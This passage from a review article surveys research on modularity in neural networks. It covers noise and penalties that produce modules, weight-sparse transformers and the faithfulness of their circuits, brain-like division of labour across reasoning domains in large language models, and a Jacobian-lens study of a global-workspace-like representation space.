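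The researchers then kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation and set the rest to zero. The network still did that calculation fairly well but became worse at the others. The researchers could also compute *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining by feeding the addition part's result into the multiplication part. At the stronger penalties, this worked at least as well as the full network.

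The parts still worked after the researchers separated them, which is good evidence of functional modularity. But the tasks had separate outputs, and the researchers knew in advance what the parts should be. They could also recombine parts from networks without the penalty, although those parts were much larger. The penalty therefore seems to have made the modules more compact and selective, but not to have been necessary for reusing them. Shi and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who link modularity in recurrent networks to task demands, network capacity and how the connections grow.

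### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are noisy, and a neuron's firing usually varies more when it fires faster. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) tested whether this kind of noise favours modules.

Two units can show why it might. Suppose they have to pass on two numbers, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. In a separate code, one unit carries *a* and the other carries *b*, so their activities are 1 and 0. In a mixed code, the units carry (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, so both activities are about 0.71. The next layer can recover *a* and *b* from either code. The table gives the total variance of the errors in the two recovered numbers:

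| Variance of each unit's noise | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal to the unit's activity | 1 | 1.41 |

If the noise is the same for every unit, mixing the numbers does not reduce accuracy. If the noise grows with activity, the separate code is more accurate, because the unit for *b* is silent and adds no noise. But when *a* and *b* are both 1, the mixed code has the smaller error in this linear example. Qian and colleagues likewise found that linear networks with noise that grew with activity became modular when only one input was active at a time.

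Their main experiment did not need such sparse inputs. A non-linear network with three hidden layers of 32 units had to apply a different function to each of four inputs. All the connections were available, so the network could mix the inputs and separate them later. It did mix them when the noise was constant or absent. When the noise variance grew in proportion to the activity or its square, the connections formed four clusters, one for each input. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the network's answers worse.

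Penalising each unit's squared activity multiplied by its squared outgoing weights produced the same modules without noise. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units, also produced modular connections, because switching off a more active unit causes a larger disturbance.

Tanh units formed weaker modules in these experiments too. Qian and colleagues attribute this to tanh levelling off, which weakens the penalty's effect. Their measure detects clusters of connections between units, so it could miss modules that occupy subspaces, like those in the tanh networks with 11 tasks described earlier.

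Modules also required a lot of data. To learn that an output depends on only one of its four inputs, a network needs examples close enough together to show the effect of changing each input. If covering one input takes 10 examples, covering two takes about 100 and covering four takes about 10,000. In the experiments, the amount of data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues suggest that useful divisions evolved over many generations, so that development can build them before an animal starts to learn.

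They tested how much such a head start could help by building the modules in by hand. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in two opposite quarters of a circle. In most runs, the modular network was about as accurate in the two quarters it had never seen as in the two it was trained on, while a fully connected network did much worse in the unseen quarters. In two or three of 20 runs, the modular network found a different function that also fitted the training data. The task suited the modular design unusually well, because the function itself processes each input separately before combining them.

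### Wiring does not guarantee separate functions

Experiments on causes have to check for structural and functional modularity separately. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* reports that structural modularity was generally not enough to make a simple network's parts specialise, except when the wiring was extremely modular. Specialisation also required an environment with meaningfully separable features.

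Functional specialisation can appear before modular wiring, the reverse of the order the wiring explanation suggests. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks while penalising the information that two groups of units shared. In one task, the network had to remember two independent bits, each of which could change at any time. The groups' activity separated before their connections did, and the final wiring was only moderately modular. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation probably drives the changes in structure. However, their evidence for the functional division comes from correlations, and they chose the two groups before training.

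### "What" and "where"

The visual system has one pathway that mainly identifies objects and another that mainly locates them. In 1989, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn asked why the brain separates these tasks. They trained small networks to identify both the shape and the position of an object in a 5 by 5 pixel image, with nine possible shapes and nine possible positions. Networks with separate hidden units for the two tasks learned more easily and formed more efficient internal representations than networks that shared all their hidden units. This seemed to imply that natural selection would favour separate pathways.

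*Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) tested that conclusion by letting the architecture evolve in a population of 200 networks, each with 18 hidden units. A network's genes set its learning rates and how many of its hidden units served shape, position or both. Networks that learned well were more likely to survive and have offspring. At first the result supported the 1989 study, because the population soon evolved to have almost no shared units.

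Then Bullinaria changed the cost function, the formula that turns a network's errors into the number that training reduces. The 1989 study had used the sum of the squared errors. With cross-entropy, the other standard choice, which developers generally use for language models, the population evolved a completely non-modular architecture. These networks also learned clearly better than the modular ones that had evolved with squared errors. Changing how fitness was calculated made little difference.

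Doubling the hidden units to 36 did not change the result for cross-entropy. But with squared errors, modules evolved in some runs and not in others, and even a different random seed could change the outcome. The original advantage of separate pathways therefore depended on a particular learning rule and a network with barely enough units for the task.

Bullinaria draws no firm conclusion about brains from this. Evolution may have given them efficient learning rules, which would favour non-modular networks, but real vision is much harder than the simulated task, which might favour modules. A later paper by Bullinaria, *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, reports that non-modular architectures were the most efficient in many cases. Separate modules can prevent two tasks from interfering with each other, but they also prevent the tasks from sharing units. Which matters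 more depends on the tasks and on how the network learns.

### Modules that a person can see

Even if modules don't help a network learn, they might help people understand it. In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training for this purpose. They gave each unit a position, penalised long connections and let units swap places when this shortened the wiring. On small problems, such as formulas made of independent parts, the trained networks separated into modules visible in a drawing of the connections.

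The evidence that these networks were more interpretable was mainly visual. A drawing with two separate clusters shows a reader where to look, and in a small network with a known formula, the reader can check the answer. But the reader still has to work out what each cluster computes, and a drawing is much less useful for a network with millions of connections.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

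In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a count instead of the visual test. They trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

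The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything outside it. They measured interpretability by counting the edges in this circuit, where an edge is one non-zero weight. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's components severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

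One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for it has only nine edges. An early layer produces two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines which closing mark the model produces.

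A circuit for nested lists led to a more demanding test. The model's task was to close a list with one bracket or two, and it seemed to estimate the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If so, it should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one open bracket gives over 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. As with the indirect-object circuit, a successful prediction is better evidence than a low edge count.

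Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The edge count also doesn't measure modularity directly, since two tasks could have small circuits that mostly overlap.

For a fixed number of total weights, making more of them zero reduced the model's ability. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both ability and interpretability, but weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this inefficiency "a terrible cost", accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean. According to Barez and colleagues, keeping these models interpretable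 beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was still hard in November 2026.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

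Dense models may also need less untangling than this approach assumes, since Arora and colleagues found their small circuits of ordinary neurons in a model with no sparsity training. The sizes of those circuits aren't directly comparable to Gao and colleagues' edge counts, because the tasks and units of measurement differ, but the finding still weakens the case for accepting such a large drawback.

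### Small circuits that describe the wrong computation

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, and Drori then checked whether they described what the full model did.

One check used a nonsensical task in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence beginning with a man's name and "when" after one beginning with a woman's name. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Apparently, by removing components that interfered, the search could produce a circuit for a task the model had never learned.

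Another check used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The examples Drori used to find the circuit always paired a male name with a female one, so matching the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second worked equally well. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences. Some components also responded to different things in the circuit and in the full model.

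Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Part of the problem may be specific to this replication, which used zero ablation because that gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues had used, might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 components even for choosing a pronoun. A measure that rewards small circuits will favour a search that finds them, whether or not they are the right ones.

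### Explaining single weights and single neurons

Two later studies avoided this problem by testing individual parts of a network on ordinary text, without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the words where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules to describe those words. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

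To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all words did not count. The strictest version of the test used ten new samples of text:

| Model | Training | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model, Python code | Sparse | 15% |
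| Drori's model, short stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's model, short stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | Dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they had the same design and training text. Sparse training made a non-zero weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but about 90% of these weights still had none. The true share with a reliable rule may be higher, since the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to meaning. The percentages also depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models did not.

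Examining the weights sometimes revealed more detail than examining the neurons. One neuron in the code model seemed to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate roles, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that these rules show when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activity instead of connections. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active for any token. To measure interpretability, they tested how well a language model given a short description of a neuron could predict which pieces of text would activate that neuron. Average accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and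 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so the extra neurons alone did not explain the improvement.

Circuits in this model were small as well. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its predicted word, and the median across the examples was 12 neurons. But each circuit explained only one prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole task.

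The sparse model is also useful for checking other methods, because the researchers know which neurons produced each layer's output. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions each method found with those the neurons used. The average similarity was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder probably did better because it had to reproduce what the layer does to its input, while the autoencoder only had to rebuild the output. Even with the right number of features and the right level of sparsity, neither method recovered the neurons exactly.

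## Do language models divide labour the way the human brain does?

The human brain has separate networks for language, formal reasoning, thinking about other minds and predicting how objects behave. Earlier searches for the same division in language models had conflicting results, but a study from August 2026 found it in six fairly large models. Whether this reveals a general principle of intelligence depends on which neurons the study compared and where the models could have learned the pattern.

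### Four networks in the human brain

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localizer, a test that scans people's brains as they read sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the same areas respond much less to music and arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas have serious trouble with language, but they largely keep their ability to do arithmetic, reason and understand what others are thinking.

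The multiple demand network, in frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain, responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, whether spatial, verbal or mathematical. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what someone believes or wants. Its localizer contrasts ten stories about a false belief, which require thinking about a mind, with ten about a photograph, map or sign that misrepresents the world, which don't. Han, Andreas and colleagues add a fourth network, for intuitive physics, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). For evidence about these last three networks, studies of language models rely mainly on brain scans, which show where activity rises but not what a person would lose without that area.

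Some neuroscientists don't accept this view. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention critics who think the case for a distinct language network relies too heavily on brain scans. Others doubt that language can be separated from its uses at all.

### Faces and objects in vision networks

Early evidence that training alone can produce such a division came from image recognition. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained on faces were poor at recognising objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed one system for faces and another for objects, although nothing in their design favoured this. According to MIT News' *An optimized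 solution for face recognition*, the two tasks shared the early stages of processing, and only the final stages were specific to faces, much as in the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concluded that people have a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". That may be right for faces, but in Bullinaria's simulations of shape and position, the best arrangement changed with the training rule.

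### Localizers applied to language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the language localizer on ten language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each number in the stream at each layer as one unit, so a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers had 131,072 units. They then set to zero the 1% of units whose response to sentences most reliably exceeded their response to made-up words.

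This badly damaged language in all ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units set to zero, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". The results for reasoning were mixed. Setting units that preferred hard arithmetic to easy arithmetic to zero had a specific effect on mathematics in only three of the ten models, and doing the same to units from the theory of mind localizer had a specific effect on questions about beliefs in only four.

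*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed up with 11 language models and five models that also process images. Zeroing the units that the localizers selected did not do significantly more damage than zeroing random units, or even the least responsive ones. Zeroing units from the mathematics localizer also impaired theory of mind more than zeroing units from the theory of mind localizer did. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that the localizers contained too few kinds of problem.

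Hanna and colleagues doubt the language result as well. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so a method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select them. Storing these units' values less precisely can be enough to ruin a model. A small random sample will usually miss them, so units with equally large activations would have been a fairer control. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across many tasks.

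*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports separate clusters for language, demanding problems and theory of mind in a model whose training encouraged nearby units to respond alike. The theory of mind units were only weakly selective. As Han and colleagues point out, the study did not test whether the model's performance depended on any of these clusters.

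### Grammar and reasoning in smaller models

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or understand people). Hanna and colleagues tested whether five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters separate the two. The formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and giving the plural of invented words such as "trult". The functional tasks included naming capitals and remembering which box contains an apple.

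For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Formal tasks therefore had little more in common with one another than with functional tasks. The human language network, by contrast, responds to both grammar and word meaning. Most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between MLP layers.

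Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, which can give a different answer from measuring overlap. Suppose two circuits have ten connections each and share two of them, so their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. Each circuit will do fairly well on the other's task if the shared connections account for most of the performance on both tasks, but will fail if they contribute very little.

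On this test, a formal circuit recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and a functional circuit recovered 14% on another functional task. When the tasks were of different kinds, the medians were 1% and 5%. All these figures are low, but a clustering algorithm that used them put the formal tasks in their own group. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of connections. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found shared units within one part of grammar.

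### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han and colleagues thought the "functional" category combined several abilities that the brain separates. They collected 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

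Each task consisted of pairs of questions that differed in one detail. For example, a model had to say how Ali feels after winning a competition in one question and after losing it in the other. The researchers used attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

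They measured overlap the same way as Hanna and colleagues, but between sets of neurons. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. In a model with 2 million neurons, each task would have 2,000 top neurons. Two tasks would share about 460 of them at 12.9% overlap and about 120 at 3.0%, compared with about two for random sets of the same size. The domains are therefore largely separate, but they share far more top neurons than chance would produce. Even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

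To test causation, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and patched them while the model did another. The new values came from the other version of the question, such as the one in which Ali loses. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points if they were not. The results varied between domains:

| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
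|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 25.9 figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons because it has so many tasks. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant, so the causal evidence for a separate social system is the weakest.

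The size of the losses also depends on the kind of intervention. Han and colleagues explain that inserting values from the other version of a question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B they also tried mean ablation, which only removes information. This caused losses within a domain of 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and about 2 for the other two domains, compared with 1 point or less across domains. The neurons were still selective, but the model kept most of its performance without them.

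Removing more neurons had a more visible effect. The researchers set the top 5% of neurons for one domain to zero and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when the physical reasoning neurons were removed instead. This looks like a double dissociation, though it is a single example.

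The four systems are in separate places in the brain, but in the models their neurons are mixed together in the middle and later layers. Only language neurons are common in the early layers. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and that their patterns of skills partly resemble the distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains.

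### Shared computation or shared vocabulary?

Social questions mention people and feelings, and physical questions mention objects and materials. Neurons that merely detect these topics could produce the same groups without doing any reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by asking a clustering algorithm to sort the 46 tasks into four groups, first by their shared neurons and then by the similarity of their prompts. They scored each result against the four domains with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match:

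| What the algorithm compared | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meanings | 0.39 |
| Word meanings | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 |

Shared neurons were still associated with shared domains after the researchers corrected for each kind of similarity. The remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations after correcting for sentence meaning and 0.38 to 0.47 after correcting for the other measures. So topic probably explains part of the pattern, but not all.

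As another control, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a question right 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. It usually chose the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, but this fell to 1.6 times without the language tasks. The prompts and the method alone therefore don't produce the full pattern.

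However, GPT-2 hardly responded to the details that distinguished the questions, so it can't show what a model would look like if it responded to those details without reasoning about them. Prompt format may also have an influence, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and many arithmetic tasks are versions of one another in words or symbols. A stricter test would use questions from all four domains about the same people and objects, in the same format.

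### Is modularity a general principle?

Han and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests it is a good solution to a problem they both faced. Brains and language models developed in very different ways. If both separate the same kinds of work, modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems.

The brain's modules may have evolved because they save energy and not because they improve thinking, but this is hard to test by studying brains alone. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it can save energy by keeping most neurons inactive at any time. One way to do this is to use a separate group of neurons for each kind of task. Language models offer a useful comparison because nothing in their training penalises them for activating more neurons. They became specialised anyway, so specialisation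 does not require pressure to save energy. That pressure could still have been the main cause in brains, because different causes can lead to the same arrangement.

The researchers explain this division of labour as a way to avoid interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to follow a logical argument, guess a motive and work out a bullet's path, all at once. If the same neurons did all three, their signals could get mixed up, and learning about one subject could make the model worse at another. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it against the other causes of modularity.

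Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, but language models learn from text written by people whose brains already have these networks, which weakens the comparison. People also tend to write proofs, computer code and love stories as separate kinds of text, so a model could learn the division from its training data. Han and colleagues stress that the models' training is entirely different from evolution, but that doesn't address this objection, which is about the training data. GPT-2 also learned from human text but lacked the full pattern, so human text alone is not enough, though a stronger model may learn more from it. The vision networks that separated faces from objects are better evidence of independent development because they learned from images, but that division is much narrower.

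The researchers also chose the four domains in advance. The clustering result partly addresses this concern, because the algorithm did not use the tasks' domain labels. But it had to form exactly four groups, so the result doesn't show that the models have four systems rather than three or ten. Han and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscientists have not directly tested many of the 46 tasks in the brain, so some of the assignments are well-motivated guesses.

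The resemblance is doubtful for formal reasoning. The human multiple demand network responds to difficult problems of many kinds, but the models' formal reasoning neurons had little effect on physical or social questions. The study did not compare hard and easy problems, so it is unclear whether the models have a general system for hard ones. Models do seem to share a finer detail of the human pattern. People use overlapping brain areas to think about other minds and to work out what a speaker means, and *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models also combine these two abilities.

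The main comparison is also limited because it covers only the most important 0.1% of neurons. When Han and colleagues included the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4. They argue that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking, and that larger sets overlap more by chance. But two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the overlap across domains is not due to chance. The models seem to have a small specialised core for each domain and a much larger set of neurons shared by several domains. This may also explain why Hanna and colleagues, who needed circuits large enough to preserve most of the model's performance, found so little difference in overlap.

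### Specialised neurons and mixed neurons

Saha and colleagues found that networks can keep functions in separate subspaces even when no single neuron is specialised, whereas Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for different functions. Both findings can be right, partly because the studies compared different sets of functions. Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning, which a model has to process together in every sentence. Han and colleagues grouped grammar with word meaning and compared that domain with arithmetic or emotions. This pattern matches the brain scans, in which language is separate from arithmetic but grammar is not separate from meaning.

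How specialised a model looks also depends on which component is studied. The units in the localizer studies were coordinates of the residual stream. Every layer takes weighted sums of these coordinates as input, so there is little to confine a function to a single coordinate. Han and colleagues studied the neurons inside the MLP layers, where features are more likely to line up with individual neurons, as Arora and colleagues had suggested. The same model could therefore look specialised inside its MLP layers and mixed in its residual stream.

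A neuron can be among the most important for one task and still contribute to others. Suppose a study selects the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, and a neuron must add 5 points to the score for the right answer to be selected. A neuron that adds 10 points in arithmetic and 2 points in questions about emotions will count only as an arithmetic neuron, although removing it would also weaken the answers about emotions. A study that counts any effect on a second function would classify the same neuron as mixed.

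## Do language models have a global workspace?

A system that divides its work among specialised parts has to combine their results. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how the brain does this. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models develop something with a similar function, although nobody designs it into them.

### A shared space between specialised processors

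According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement. They work in parallel and largely in isolation, much like Fodor's encapsulated modules. The workspace can hold very little at a time, but whatever enters it becomes available to all the processors. Someone who notices a dog can name it, remember its owner or step out of its way, because language, memory and movement can all use the visual information. The theory therefore assumes that the brain has modules and describes how they share information.

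*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes the version of global workspace theory that Dehaene and Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, neurons with long axons amplify a selected piece of information and share it across the cortex. These neurons are densest in the prefrontal and parietal areas and parts of the temporal lobe. One sign of entry into the workspace is ignition, a sudden jump in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. If the stimulus is too weak, activity stays in the specialised areas and quickly dies away. Another sign is limited capacity. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see another, such as a person dressed as a gorilla.

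Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations with five properties that the theory associates with the workspace:

| Property | What it means in a language model |
|---|---|
| Verbal report | The model can name the content when asked |
| Directed modulation | Instructions can bring the content in or partly keep it out |
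| Internal reasoning | The content serves as an unspoken step towards an answer |
| Flexible generalisation | Many different operations can use the same content |
| Selectivity | Routine processing does not depend on it |

Neuroscientists often call information with these properties "consciously accessible". Gurnee and colleagues use the term only for this functional role and take no position on subjective experience.

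### The Jacobian lens

The researchers started from the first property and searched the residual stream for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

A small change to the stream at one layer changes the stream after the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry shows how quickly one number in the final stream changes when one number in the earlier stream does. The researchers calculated Jacobians on 1,000 prompts resembling the text used in training and averaged them. For layer ℓ, the result is

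*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)],

where *h* is the stream and E is the average over prompts, token positions *t*, and positions *t*′ at or after *t*.

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J*(ℓ), which estimates its typical effect on the final stream. They then apply the steps the model itself uses to turn the final stream into probabilities:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ)*h*)).

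Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and the matrix *W* converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation most disposes the model to output.

The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. In one prompt, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider", and raising the second by 1 adds 3. In another prompt, raising the first still adds 2, but raising the second subtracts 3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens direction for "spider" is (2, 0). Attribution patching, which uses the gradient from a single prompt, would weight both coordinates.

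An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*(ℓ), so it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable words at earlier layers where the logit lens does not.

### From word directions to the J-space

The lens gives one direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. A model has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these vectors may cover the whole stream when combined freely. Similarly, in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, every point in the plane is a combination of two of the directions with no negative weights. If each combination can use only one direction, the combinations cover only three rays.

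Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of combinations of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. To find an activation's J-space component, they search for the combination closest to the activation. The remainder lies outside the J-space. Different activations use different vectors, so the J-space doesn't have one fixed set of axes, unlike the subspaces that Saha and colleagues removed from recurrent networks.

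The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, after correcting for what random directions would explain. So if it produces most of the model's performance on a task, that is not because it makes up a large share of that variance.

### Swapping one concept for another

Most of the causal tests swap two concepts. Suppose "soccer" and "rugby" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and an activation measures 4 along the soccer vector and 1 along the rugby vector. The swap changes these values to 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation the same.

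When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped it for "rugby", the model's answer changed to "rugby". This is unsurprising because the method selects directions that promote words. A better test is whether other directions carrying the same concept would work equally well.

The researchers tested this by building a representation of each concept without the lens, using the model's activations when it was asked about that concept. They split each representation into a J-space component, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder, then scaled both parts to the same strength. Swapping in another concept's J-space component put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when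 they held the relevant J-space values fixed, so the remainder had apparently been acting through the J-space.

Reasoning is a harder test because the swapped word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model outputs "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

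Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model computes the number from the animal. If the vector for "ant" simply contained some of the vector for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth in the network.

Another experiment tested whether different operations use the same representation. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China each time. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The swap worked least well for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them along directions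 the lens misses. The evidence for flexible use is therefore good for countries but mixed overall.

Instructions can also change what appears in the lens. The model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, but neither word appeared in the copied text. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept was never mentioned.

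### Tasks that survive without the J-space

For selectivity, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped the true language for another and gave the model several tasks. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
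| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it does) | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

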